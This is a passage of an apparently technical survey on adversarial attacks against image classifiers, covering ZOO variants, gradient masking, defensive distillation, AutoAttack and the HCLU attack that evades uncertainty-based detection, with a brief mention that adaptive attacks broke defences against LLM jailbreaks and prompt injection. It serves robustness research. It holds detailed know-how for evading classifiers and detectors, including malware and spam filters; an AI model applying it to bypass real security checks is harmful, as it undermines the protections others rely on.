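Seo and Jeon (2025) returned to ZOO's one-feature-at-a-time estimates in *FP-ZOO*. They argue that ZOO succeeds on large images more because of resizing than because of the optimisation, and that resizing makes the changes easier to see. FP-ZOO works at full resolution and divides the image into patches. In each round, the attacker picks 16 patches, favouring those that have already changed most, and updates eight random features in each. In a small share of rounds, the attacker picks the patches purely at random, so that the attack doesn't keep returning to the ones it changed first.

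The main comparison used 100 ImageNet images per network:

| Network | Goal | FP-ZOO | ZOO | SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Any wrong class | 97% | 95% | 100% |
| Inception v3 | Any wrong class | 79% | 76% | 92% |
| DenseNet-121 | Any wrong class | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | Chosen class | 10% | 11% | 74% |
| Inception v3 | Chosen class | 2% | 2% | 55% |
| DenseNet-121 | Chosen class | 20% | 20% | 82% |

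FP-ZOO was 7 to 11 seconds faster per image than ZOO in the untargeted tests, but its success rates were nearly the same. SimBA did at least as well as both in every row. The abstract reports 97 to 100% success on ImageNet, but that range leaves out Inception v3.

Seo and Jeon did not run either version of ZOO with its best settings. They switched off resizing for ZOO, although the attack on the bagel had failed without gradual enlargement. They also fixed c at 0.01 for FP-ZOO and turned off the search for c in ZOO, whereas Chen and colleagues had used 10 on Inception v3. Seo and Jeon's own tests on a CIFAR-10 network suggest that 0.01 is too low. Raising c to 0.1 increased FP-ZOO's success rate from 94.8% to 100% and cut the average time from 26 seconds to 6. The very low targeted success rates may therefore be due more to c than to patches.

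The paper's query counts are hard to use. It reports an average of about 22 queries for FP-ZOO on one CIFAR-100 network, but a single round of 128 features takes 256 queries. The reported figures may count rounds instead of queries, in which case the 551 listed for ResNet-50 would mean about 141,000 queries.

### Searching inside an image generator

Chen, Cheng and colleagues took the idea of a smaller search space further by using Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images by removing noise in steps. Their attack converts the original image to the generator's compressed representation, adds noise by running the last five steps in reverse, and then removes it step by step. Before the first denoising step and after each one, the attacker queries the target and adjusts the representation to make a wrong class more likely. The remaining steps smooth these adjustments into a natural-looking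 image.

They tried six score-based methods for the adjustments. Each could spend 120 queries at each of the six points, or 720 per image, on 1,000 ImageNet images and eleven networks. The table shows the average accuracy that was left, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Method | How it chooses a change | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | Random directions, one-sided differences | 12.1% |
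| NES | Random directions, symmetric differences | 12.6% |
| SignHunter | Flips the signs of ever smaller blocks | 14.3% |
| Bandits | Running guess of the gradient | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | Random squares | 24.1% |
| SimBA | One coordinate at a time | 70.8% |

ZOsignSGD compares each changed input with the same unchanged one, so it can test almost twice as many directions as NES with the same number of queries. Square Attack did worse than Bandits and SignHunter here, although it beat both on ordinary pixels. SimBA came last by a wide margin, probably because it can adjust only a tiny part of the representation with so few queries, which is also why single-feature estimates are inefficient under an L∞ limit.

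The attacker can also steer the generator towards the class that the target currently ranks second. This takes at most five more queries and lowers the target's accuracy under ZOsignSGD to 6.1%, but the images score worse on a standard statistical measure of naturalness. The unsteered version, with 720 queries, still reduced the average accuracy of four adversarially trained networks to 9.6%.

The 720 queries are about 1/530 of ZOO's limit on Inception v3, but the attacks solve different problems. The diffusion attack limits how far each adjustment can move the compressed representation and does not limit the change to the pixels. ZOO uses many of its queries to keep that change small.

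## What happens when a model's gradients mislead the attacker?

JSMA and PGD use gradients to choose their changes, so they fail when the gradients are zero or point the wrong way. Researchers call this gradient masking if adversarial examples still exist nearby. A masked model looks robust in tests, but an attacker who searches differently can fool it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, and found masking in seven.

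Some designers add a step that blocks gradients. A network can also learn to mask its gradients, for example during adversarial training against a weak attack such as FGSM.

### Saturated outputs

Multiplying both logits of the toy model by 200 doesn't change the predicted class for any input, so the smallest successful L2 change is still 0.196. But the margin at (0.2, 0.5, 0.6) is now −180, which gives B a probability of about 10^−78. A 32-bit floating-point number can't represent anything that small, so the computer stores 0 for B and 1 for A. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to B's probability, so it is also zero, and PGD doesn't move from the original input. A random start helps only if it lands close enough to the boundary that the computer stores B's probability as more than 0.

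JSMA also fails on this model if it uses probabilities, because every entry in its Jacobian is zero. It still works if it uses logits, because multiplying the logits by 200 multiplies every saliency score by 40,000 and leaves their order unchanged.

ZOO does not always help, because finite differences also fail where the output is flat. If the attacker moves x1 up and down by 0.0001, the model returns probabilities of 0 and 1 both times, so the estimated derivative is zero. The attacker would have to raise x1 by about 0.2 to lift B's probability to two billionths, which a 32-bit number can hold. The problem would disappear if the service returned accurate log probabilities.

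### Non-differentiable steps

Suppose the original toy model rounds each feature to one decimal place before computing its logits. The output is then constant between jumps, so JSMA and PGD get zero gradients almost everywhere. ZOO's usual step of 0.0001 is too small to reach the next jump. With a step of 0.1, its gradient estimate for x1 is −4, the same as without rounding.

Athalye and colleagues get around such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the model unchanged to get its output, but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For rounding, the approximation can leave the input unchanged, which restores the gradient (4, 1, −2). With an L∞ budget of 0.16, one FGSM step then reaches (0.36, 0.66, 0.44). The model rounds this to (0.4, 0.7, 0.4) and predicts B by a margin of 0.5. The rounding defence helped the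 attacker here, since the margin would have been only 0.22 without it.

BPDA gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the approximation to compute the model's output as well as its gradients worked far worse, and against one defence it didn't work at all.

### Randomness

Some defences randomly transform the input or randomly change the network each time it runs. PGD then follows the gradient for one random draw, which may be a poor direction for the next. The randomness can hinder JSMA more, because JSMA never undoes a change, even one based on a misleading draw.

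ZOO is especially sensitive to randomness because it divides a small difference by a tiny step. If the value it measures varies by about 0.01 between queries, the difference between two measurements is off by about 0.014. Dividing by 0.0002 turns this into an error of about 70 in a derivative whose true value is −4. The attacker would need to average about 5,000 pairs of queries to reduce the error to 1. According to Carlini and colleagues, randomised models are the most common kind of model that defeats gradient-free attacks.

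A white-box attacker can average the gradient over many random draws before each step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye and colleagues used EOT, BPDA and, for defences with vanishing or exploding gradients, a change of variables. They reduced six of the seven defences that masked their gradients to between 0 and 9% accuracy, though three of these results are for the defence without the adversarial training its inventors had combined it with. The seventh, on MNIST, kept 55% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which showed no signs of gradient masking, kept 47%.

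### How defensive distillation fooled JSMA

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that turned out to work mainly by saturating the outputs. It uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before exponentiating. A higher temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly. The defender:

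1. trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100;
2. relabels the training images with that network's probabilities, so that a 7 might become "80% seven, 20% one";
3. trains a second network of the same size on the new labels, at the same temperature;
4. sets the temperature back to 1 when the second network is in use.

Papernot and colleagues tested distillation as a defence against JSMA. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They found that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of 10^30, and took this as a sign that the network had become smoother and less sensitive to small changes.

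Carlini and Wagner gave a different explanation. The second network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger than usual, because the softmax divides them by 100 during training. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the defender removes the division, these logits saturate the softmax, so the unlikely classes' probabilities usually round to zero, and so do the gradients. A small gradient shows only that the output is flat near the input, and the decision boundary can still be close.

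The version of JSMA used in the distillation tests worked with probabilities, so it had no usable derivatives. The logit version also failed. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to JSMA giving every class equal weight, a flaw that Weighted JSMA later corrected, and argue that larger logits magnify the problem. But scaling the logits alone doesn't change the order of the saliency scores, so distillation must also have changed how the logits respond to the pixels relative to one another.

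The first successful attack on defensive distillation was a repaired JSMA. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scaled down the inputs to the softmax and made two other small changes. The attack then caused the model to misclassify 96.4% of MNIST images as the target class, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

Carlini and Wagner's later attacks minimised the difference between logits. The gradient of this loss doesn't pass through the softmax, so saturation doesn't affect it. The L0, L2 and L∞ versions all succeeded on every image. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no protection, although the average L2 change for a random target rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure nearly doubled, but 0.60 is still a small change to an image in that dataset.

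The temperature experiment is the clearest evidence of masking. In the original tests on MNIST, raising the temperature from 1 to 5 to 100 lowered JSMA's success rate from 91% to 24% to 0.5%. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their L2 attack, the temperature had no relation to the size of the change needed (correlation −0.05). A higher temperature made adversarial examples harder for JSMA to find, but did not move them further from the original images.

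An attacker could also avoid the distilled network's gradients by making adversarial examples on an ordinary network. These transferred to the distilled network with nearly 100% success at κ = 40, while transfer to a second ordinary network reached similar success at κ = 20. Dividing the logits by T restores the distilled network's gradients for other attacks, but FGSM still failed after this correction, and the reason remains unexplained.

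### Signs of a faulty evaluation

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack shouldn't succeed more often. If it does, the white-box attack is missing adversarial examples. Gradient masking is a likely cause, though a badly chosen step size can have the same effect. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because an average can hide the images on which only the black-box attack succeeds. If the black-box attack does worse, masking is still possible, because a flat output can defeat both attacks.

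Athalye and colleagues list several other signs, each with its own limits:

- **FGSM beats PGD.** PGD may be stuck because of masking, but the cause can also be a step size that is too small, as in the tabular-data test described earlier.
- **A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.** A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so a working attack should do at least as well. But the success rate may already be close to 100%, or the steps may be too short to use the extra budget.
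- **An attack with no limit sometimes fails.** This shows that the attack is faulty, since an L∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same grey square. It doesn't show why. A masked model can also pass this test if the attack finds only very large changes.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.** Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 points. Finding none is weak evidence of robustness, because random changes to thousands of features mostly cancel out.

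Carlini and colleagues include most of these tests in their checklist, but call the checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". A defence could pass every item and still be useless, and the defence by Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest of the time, didn't satisfy them all.

A more direct test is to plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, keep all of a defended network except its last layer. For each test image, they sample points well inside the allowed region and others on its edge, then train a new last layer to separate the two groups, which makes the edge points adversarial examples. If the attack finds no adversarial example in this modified network, its failure against the original network is weak evidence that the original is robust.

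The test flagged the original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences. One attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images. The researchers who ran it had left some of the network's normalisation layers in training mode, so the model changed during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected this and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

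A flawed evaluation can still pass the planted test. One passed even though its attack moved images away from the predicted class instead of the true class, which sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test couldn't detect this flaw because the modified network classifies every original image correctly.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that researchers could run on any model without tuning the test itself. They changed PGD's step size and loss, then combined the modified attack with two others.

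AutoPGD, a version of PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε and decides at fixed checkpoints whether to halve it. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if it kept the step size at that checkpoint and has not improved on its best loss since then. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. Long early steps explore the region before shorter ones search around the best point.

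The new loss, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is

DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i ) / ( z_π1 − z_π3 )

where z_y is the true class's logit, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. With logits of 5, 3 and 1, where 5 belongs to the true class, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 200 gives −400/800, which is still −0.5. A defender therefore can't weaken the attack just by scaling up the logits. (The loss needs at least three classes, so it doesn't apply to the toy model.)

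Changing the loss lowered robust accuracy more than changing the step-size rule. Across 43 models, robust accuracy averaged 54.84% under PGD with cross-entropy and the fixed step size that worked best overall. AutoPGD lowered this average only to 54.00% with cross-entropy, but to 48.53% with the DLR loss.

AutoAttack runs AutoPGD once with cross-entropy and once with a targeted version of DLR. It adds FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. The table shows why the combination helps, using five CIFAR-10 models named after the first author of the paper that proposed each one. The figures are accuracies in per cent at an L∞ budget of about 8/255:

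| Model | No attack | Reported under attack | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 43.2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Wang | 92.8 | 58.6 | 59.1 | 33.6 | 31.2 | 64.2 | 29.4 |

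The Atzmon model has saturated outputs, so its cross-entropy gradients were almost all zero. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD effective again. On the Xiao model, FAB never succeeded and Square Attack did best. On the Wang model, AutoPGD with cross-entropy overestimated robust accuracy by about 30 percentage points, but Square Attack did even worse, so comparing the two would not have revealed the gradient masking.

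Croce and Hein tested 49 models without random components and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The exception differed by only 0.03 points, and its inventors had used a test with 180 restarts that needed far more computation. For randomised models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step. All nine results were lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

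### Attacks adapted to the defence

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum, since a fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness specific to one model. Two of the stronger attacks that Zimmermann and colleagues examined came from AutoAttack. Both greatly lowered the accuracy of the defences they were used on but failed the planted-example test, so even stronger attacks may exist.

AutoAttack is still the standard tool for RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Some researchers shorten it to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB and reports accuracies about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses FGSM and PGD instead because AutoAttack reduced nearly all ordinary networks to below 10% accuracy, which made them hard to compare. It also cites criticism that AutoAttack's changes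 are easy to detect. Two of the paper's training setups improved robustness only under the weaker attacks, but the differences were not statistically significant.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses the warning signs to defend its own method. The attacks grew stronger with more steps and larger budgets, and Square Attack was weaker than AutoAttack's white-box attacks. These results are better evidence than a comparison with a single white-box attack, but they don't replace an adaptive attack. To design one, a researcher studies why existing attacks might fail against the defence and changes the loss, the gradient calculation or the search accordingly. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without an adaptive attack fundamentally flawed.

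*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests a defence that randomly shifts images before looking for manufacturing faults. AutoAttack doesn't apply directly because the system has no logits, so the researchers combined PGD with BPDA and averaged each gradient over ten random shifts. This adaptive attack lowered the detection score by 5 to 10 points more than ordinary PGD on most tests, but did slightly worse on one dataset. An attacker with more information shouldn't do worse, so the attack probably needed more tuning there.

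Even established defences need this kind of scrutiny. *Auto-ART* (2026) calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". It cites evidence that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients at some batch sizes and learning rates. It also cites work showing that faulty gradient calculations made defences that clean images with diffusion models look more robust than they were.

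The same advice now applies to language models. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) asks anyone proposing a defence to try their best to adapt existing attacks to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adapted attacks to 12 well-known defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and broke all of them fully or substantially.

Adapting attacks takes a lot of work. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release their code and trained models. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether AI agents can do some of this work. The agent writes an attack against a published image defence and submits 1,000 altered images, and its score depends on how many the defended model still classifies correctly.

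## What does a high-confidence low-uncertainty attack optimise?

Attacks that look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification stop near the decision boundary, so a system that rejects uncertain predictions can catch many of their adversarial examples. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues found in *How Wrong Am I?* (2017) that even untuned uncertainty thresholds did this in many scenarios. HCLU is designed to evade such a check by finding the smallest change that makes the model confident in a wrong prediction, while keeping its uncertainty no higher than on the original input.

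### Gaussian process classifiers

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights. A Gaussian process classifier keeps the training data and compares each new input with all of it. It measures similarity with a function called a kernel. Grosse and colleagues used the most common one, the RBF (radial basis function) kernel, which in its simplest form is

k(x, x′) = exp( −‖x − x′‖₂² / 2ℓ² )

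The similarity between two inputs is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The length scale ℓ determines how quickly it falls. At a distance of ℓ the similarity is 0.61, at 2ℓ it is 0.14, and at 3ℓ it is 0.01. With a short length scale, each training point affects only predictions close to it. ℓ is usually fitted to the data during training.

The classifier assumes that every input has an unknown score f(x), positive for class B and negative for class A. Before it sees any data, it treats the scores at any set of inputs as draws from a joint normal distribution with mean zero, in which the kernel gives the covariances. Similar inputs therefore tend to have similar scores. The training data then rule out functions that don't fit, and the remaining ones give a normal distribution for the score at a new input x:

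mean: μ(x) = kᵀK⁻¹y

variance: v(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k

K contains the similarities between all pairs of training inputs, k contains the similarities between x and each training input, and y contains the training scores. The mean is a weighted sum of these scores. Without any data, the variance would be k(x, x) = 1, and the second term subtracts the uncertainty that the training points remove. Far from the data, every entry of k is close to zero, so the second term is small and the variance is close to 1. The training scores don't appear in the variance formula, so the variance depends only on where x lies relative to the training inputs.

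These formulas assume that the training scores are known, but classification data contain only labels. *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes* (Williams and Barber, 1998) converts the score to a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−f), which is equivalent to a softmax over two classes. The result then has no exact formula. *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Kuss and Rasmussen, 2005) compares two ways to approximate it. Grosse and colleagues used the simpler one, Laplace's method, which replaces the true distribution of the training scores with a normal distribution centred on the true distribution's peak. The labels can then affect the variance indirectly, but the variance still rises with distance from the data.

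### Confidence and uncertainty

The difference between confidence and uncertainty is visible in a model with one feature and two training points, an A at 1 and a B at 3. Suppose that ℓ = 1 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the training scores are known to be −1 and +1. The last column averages the logistic probability over all the scores that the model considers possible:

| Input | Mean score | Variance | Probability of B |
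|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 4.0 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 6.0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The model predicts B with a confidence of 0.65 at both 2.5 and 4, but the variance is more than three times as high at 4, which lies outside the range of the training data. The probability of B is also the same at 2, where the two training points have equal and opposite effects, and at 6, where the model has hardly any data to base a prediction on.

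An ordinary softmax network outputs only class probabilities, which can't distinguish these cases. A defender with a Gaussian process can check both confidence and uncertainty and reject an input if either looks wrong.

### The problem Grosse and colleagues posed

HCLU turns both checks into constraints:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to p(x + δ) > 0.95 and v(x + δ) ≤ v(x)

Here p is the probability that the classifier, which has two classes, assigns to the wrong one. The confidence threshold is the same for every input, but the uncertainty limit depends on the original input and is looser when that input is unusual.

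The one-feature model can illustrate the second constraint, but its confidence in B never exceeds about 0.74, so this example uses a threshold of 0.60 instead of 0.95. The original input is 1.5, which the model assigns to A with a variance of 0.18. The attacker reaches the threshold by raising the feature to 2.32, a change of 0.82, but the variance there is 0.27, which is too high. The variance falls back to 0.18 only at 2.5, so the attacker needs a change of 1.0, about 22% more than for confidence alone.

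If the attacker has to cross a gap in the training data, the uncertainty constraint can force the search to continue until it reaches data from the other class. The constraint has no effect when the first sufficiently confident point already lies among the training data.

### Why attack a Gaussian process?

Bayesian neural networks also provide uncertainty estimates, because they treat each weight as a random variable instead of a fixed number. The exact distribution of the weights is too hard to compute, so researchers approximate it, usually by sampling many sets of weights. They then measure uncertainty by how much the predictions differ between samples.

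An attacker who wants to minimise this uncertainty needs its gradient. Grosse and colleagues cite earlier visualisations showing that the uncertainty of Bayesian networks was far from smooth, with pockets of low uncertainty in places without training data. A gradient computed at one point may therefore be misleading even a short distance away. The uncertainty of a Gaussian process rises smoothly with distance from the data, and formulas give both the uncertainty and its gradient without sampling. For these reasons, Grosse and colleagues used a Gaussian process as a substitute for the network.

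Using a Gaussian process in place of a Bayesian neural network has some theoretical support, because certain very wide neural networks behave like Gaussian processes. But a network of ordinary size may behave differently, so success against the Gaussian process alone doesn't show that the attack works on Bayesian networks. HCLU examples did transfer to other models, including a Bayesian neural network. Later work has attacked the uncertainty estimates of deep networks directly, and *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) examines such attacks on adversarially trained networks.

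Some defences combine several models in the hope that a change which fools one won't fool the rest. A Gaussian process takes this further by averaging over infinitely many decision functions. A successful HCLU attack fools even that average, so averaging alone is not a reliable defence.

### The price of confidence

The three-feature toy model from the first section shows how much the confidence constraint costs by itself. For two classes, a confidence of p requires a margin of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is ln 19, or about 2.94, for a confidence of 0.95. The earlier formula for κ, (0.9 + κ)/√21, gives the L2 change when this margin takes the place of κ:

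| Confidence in B | Margin | L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.196 |
| 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.393 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.676 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.839 |

The second row gives B the same confidence that the model originally had in A, and it requires exactly twice as large a change to the input as reaching the boundary. The last row requires a change more than four times as large as the first. The resulting input, (0.932, 0.683, 0.234), is still valid. An attacker who demanded 0.99 would find no solution, because the best valid input, (1, 1, 0), gives B a probability of only 0.982.

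The change needed to reach high confidence depends on how the model scales its outputs as well as on where its boundary lies, so an overconfident model requires a smaller change. If the logits are 200 times larger, as in the example of saturated outputs, the change needed for a confidence of 0.95 shrinks from 0.839 to 0.200.

The toy model can't illustrate the uncertainty constraint. Its weights are fixed numbers, so it gives one score per input and has no variance to limit. It also has no training data for an input to be far from. Moving along its gradient always increases confidence, whereas in a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel the confidence eventually falls back to 0.5.

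### How the confidence constraint differs from κ

On the toy model, HCLU's confidence constraint and the Carlini–Wagner setting κ are interchangeable, because a lead of ln 19 always means a confidence of 0.95. In other models, a given κ doesn't correspond to a fixed confidence.

With more than two classes, κ controls only the target class's lead over the closest competing class. In a ten-class network, a lead of ln 19 gives the target a probability of almost 0.95 if the other eight classes have negligible probability, but only 0.68 if all nine competing classes are tied.

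In a Gaussian process classifier, the probability also depends on the variance of the score. A mean score of ln 19 gives a confidence of 0.95 if the variance is zero, but about 0.93 if the variance is 1, because scores below the mean reduce the average probability more than scores above it raise it. Restoring a confidence of 0.95 requires a mean of about 3.4. HCLU's confidence constraint therefore slightly discourages uncertain inputs, while its second constraint limits the variance directly.

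A large κ on one model is also a poor predictor of another model's confidence. Grosse and colleagues made adversarial examples on ordinary neural networks with κ values up to 80 and tested them on a Gaussian process classifier. The classifier's confidence did not consistently rise or fall as κ increased.

### The solver

Grosse and colleagues solved the problem with L-BFGS-B, a standard optimiser available in the Python library SciPy. It chooses each step using an estimate of the objective's curvature, which it gets by comparing changes in the input with changes in the gradient over the last few steps. For an MNIST image, storing ten steps takes 15,680 numbers, while the full table of second derivatives used by Newton's method has 784 × 784 = 614,656. The "B" stands for bounds, which keep every feature within its valid range.

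Bounds on single features are the only constraints that L-BFGS-B accepts. The limits on confidence and variance have to become part of the function that it minimises, for example as penalties:

‖δ‖₂² + c₁ · max(0, 0.95 − p(x + δ))² + c₂ · max(0, v(x + δ) − v(x))²

Each penalty is zero when the attacker meets the constraint and grows with the size of the violation. Just below a confidence of 0.95, the first penalty is almost flat, so the optimiser can shorten the change while barely increasing the penalty, and it stops slightly short of the threshold. On the toy model, with c₁ at about 1,800, it stops at a confidence of 0.948 and a change of length 0.830.

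The solver also finds only a local minimum, so a smaller successful change may exist. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that repeatedly divides a region around the input and bounds the highest and lowest class probability in each part. It can bring these bounds as close to the true values as the user asks in a finite number of steps. If the highest probability of the wrong class in the region is below 0.95, no HCLU example exists there. *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (2019) also provides a guarantee, but for attacks that start from a confidently classified input and end at a confidently misclassified one. HCLU doesn't require the original prediction to be confident.

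### Results on spam, digits and clothing

In the final version of their paper, Grosse and colleagues attacked classifiers trained on 750 samples each, for spam filtering and for pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The attack caused misclassification every time, but the confidence often stopped at about 0.948, just short of the required 0.95. The 100% success rate therefore counts all wrong predictions, whether or not they meet every constraint exactly. The shortfall makes little practical difference, since closing it on the toy model would take only a 1% larger change to the input. A penalty method would produce such a shortfall, but a solver that stops early could too.

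An earlier version of the paper reports the sizes of the changes on four tasks, including a set of malicious and harmless files:

| Task | Features | Accuracy without attack | Attack success | Average change | Change per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 57 | 92.7% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.011 |
| Malware | 1,223 | 99.4% | 100% | 39.5 | 0.032 |
| MNIST, 9 or 1 | 784 | 99.6% | 100% | 47.4 | 0.060 |
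| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 784 | 96.7% | 93% | 23.4 | 0.030 |

The paper describes these changes as L2 sizes, but they can't all be L2 distances. If pixels range from 0 to 1, the greatest possible L2 distance between two MNIST images is √784, or 28, well below 47.4. The paper's formula adds up the absolute changes to the features, which would explain the large numbers. If so, the true L2 distance for the 9-or-1 task is between 1.7 and 6.9. The figures are safer for comparing versions of HCLU than for comparing HCLU with other attacks.

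Grosse and colleagues also ran the attack without the uncertainty constraint. The average change differed by no more than 1 on three of the four tasks, and by more on the 3-or-8 task. For malware and the 9-or-1 task, a difference of 1 is at most about 2.5% of the average change, so an attacker who already wants high confidence can also get low uncertainty with almost no extra change. The spam comparison is uninformative because the average change is only 0.64, which is smaller than the possible difference of 1.

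Without the uncertainty constraint, the examples often had higher uncertainty than the originals, so a defender who checked the variance could have caught some of them. The similar sizes therefore don't show that the constraint is redundant. The results suggest that a low-uncertainty alternative often exists at nearly the same distance, but the attacker has to look for it. Equal averages also don't show that confidence and uncertainty depend on the same parts of the input, because two changes of equal size can alter different features.

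Grosse and colleagues judged by eye that the altered digits still looked like their original class. They did not test this with human participants, although Papernot and colleagues had done so for JSMA. The HCLU images that Grosse and colleagues printed were the least changed examples from each class, so typical examples may look worse.

### The version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox implements HCLU as `HighConfidenceLowUncertainty`, which accepts only Gaussian process classifiers built with the GPy library. Users can set the required confidence (`conf`, 0.95 by default), the minimum and maximum feature values (0 and 1 by default), and how far the uncertainty may rise (`unc_increase`). Setting `unc_increase` to 1.0 limits the uncertainty to its original value, which matches the constraint in the paper.

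The default for `unc_increase` is 100, which allows the uncertainty to grow to 100 times its original value. With an RBF kernel, the variance can't exceed its value far from all the data, so the default limit has no effect unless the original variance is below 1% of that maximum. In the one-feature example, the original variance was 0.18 and the maximum is 1, so the limit of 18 has no effect. Anyone who runs the attack with its default settings may be testing an attack that raises confidence without limiting uncertainty.

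The toolbox's worked example, *Gaussian Process Classification with GPy*, trains a classifier on 100 points that form two interlocking crescents, then attacks ten new points with a required confidence of 0.75 and the default uncertainty limit. Some of the attacked points move away from all the data instead of towards the other class.

The one-feature model shows why. For an input at 0.5, the A training point lies between the input and the B training point, and the model gives B a probability of 0.28. Moving right, towards the B, first brings the input closer to the A, which lowers this probability. Moving left takes the input away from both training points, and the probability of B rises towards 0.5. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore moves left and never gets a prediction of B. PGD failed on many of the points in the worked example for the same reason.

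An uncertainty limit can stop the search from taking this wrong turn, because the variance rises as the input moves away from the data. The worked example sets `unc_increase` to 0.9, which requires the result to be less uncertain than the original and keeps it closer to the training points. The limit is meant to make the examples harder to detect, but it can also make the search more reliable. It doesn't guarantee success, because an attacker who can't go left may get stuck.

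### Where the attack applies

Grosse and colleagues tested only two-class problems, and the toolbox's classifier accepts only two classes. With more classes, the model would have a separate score for each one, so the attacker would have to choose a target class and decide which variance to limit.

Gaussian processes also need much more memory and computation as the training set grows. The kernel matrix has one entry for each pair of training points, so 750 samples need 562,500 entries and the full MNIST training set of 60,000 images would need 3.6 billion. The standard calculation must also invert this matrix or do equivalent work. Training on a small sample leaves more gaps in the data, where the variance is high, so the uncertainty constraint could affect the attack differently on a model trained on more examples.

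HCLU requires more access than JSMA or PGD. A Gaussian process uses its training inputs in every prediction, so an attacker also needs the training data to compute the mean and variance exactly. An attacker without it would have to build a substitute model or estimate gradients from queries, as ZOO does. Estimating gradients would be possible only if the service reported its uncertainty along with its predictions.

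## Do Bayesian models detect or resist these attacks?

A Bayesian model might detect adversarial examples, since an altered input should lie further from the training data than an ordinary one, and the model's uncertainty rises with that distance. It might also resist them, since it averages over many possible decision functions, and a change that fools one may not fool the others. Early experiments supported both ideas, but most of them used attacks that did not account for uncertainty or that targeted a different model. Later attacks have broken Bayesian neural networks and the detectors based on them.

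### Rejecting inputs that look unfamiliar

An RBF kernel measures similarity by L2 distance alone, so how unfamiliar an altered input looks depends on how far the attack moves it. FGSM with ε = 0.3 can move each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels by 0.3, a total L2 distance of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack usually needs a distance of about 2, so its examples should be much harder for an uncertainty check to catch.

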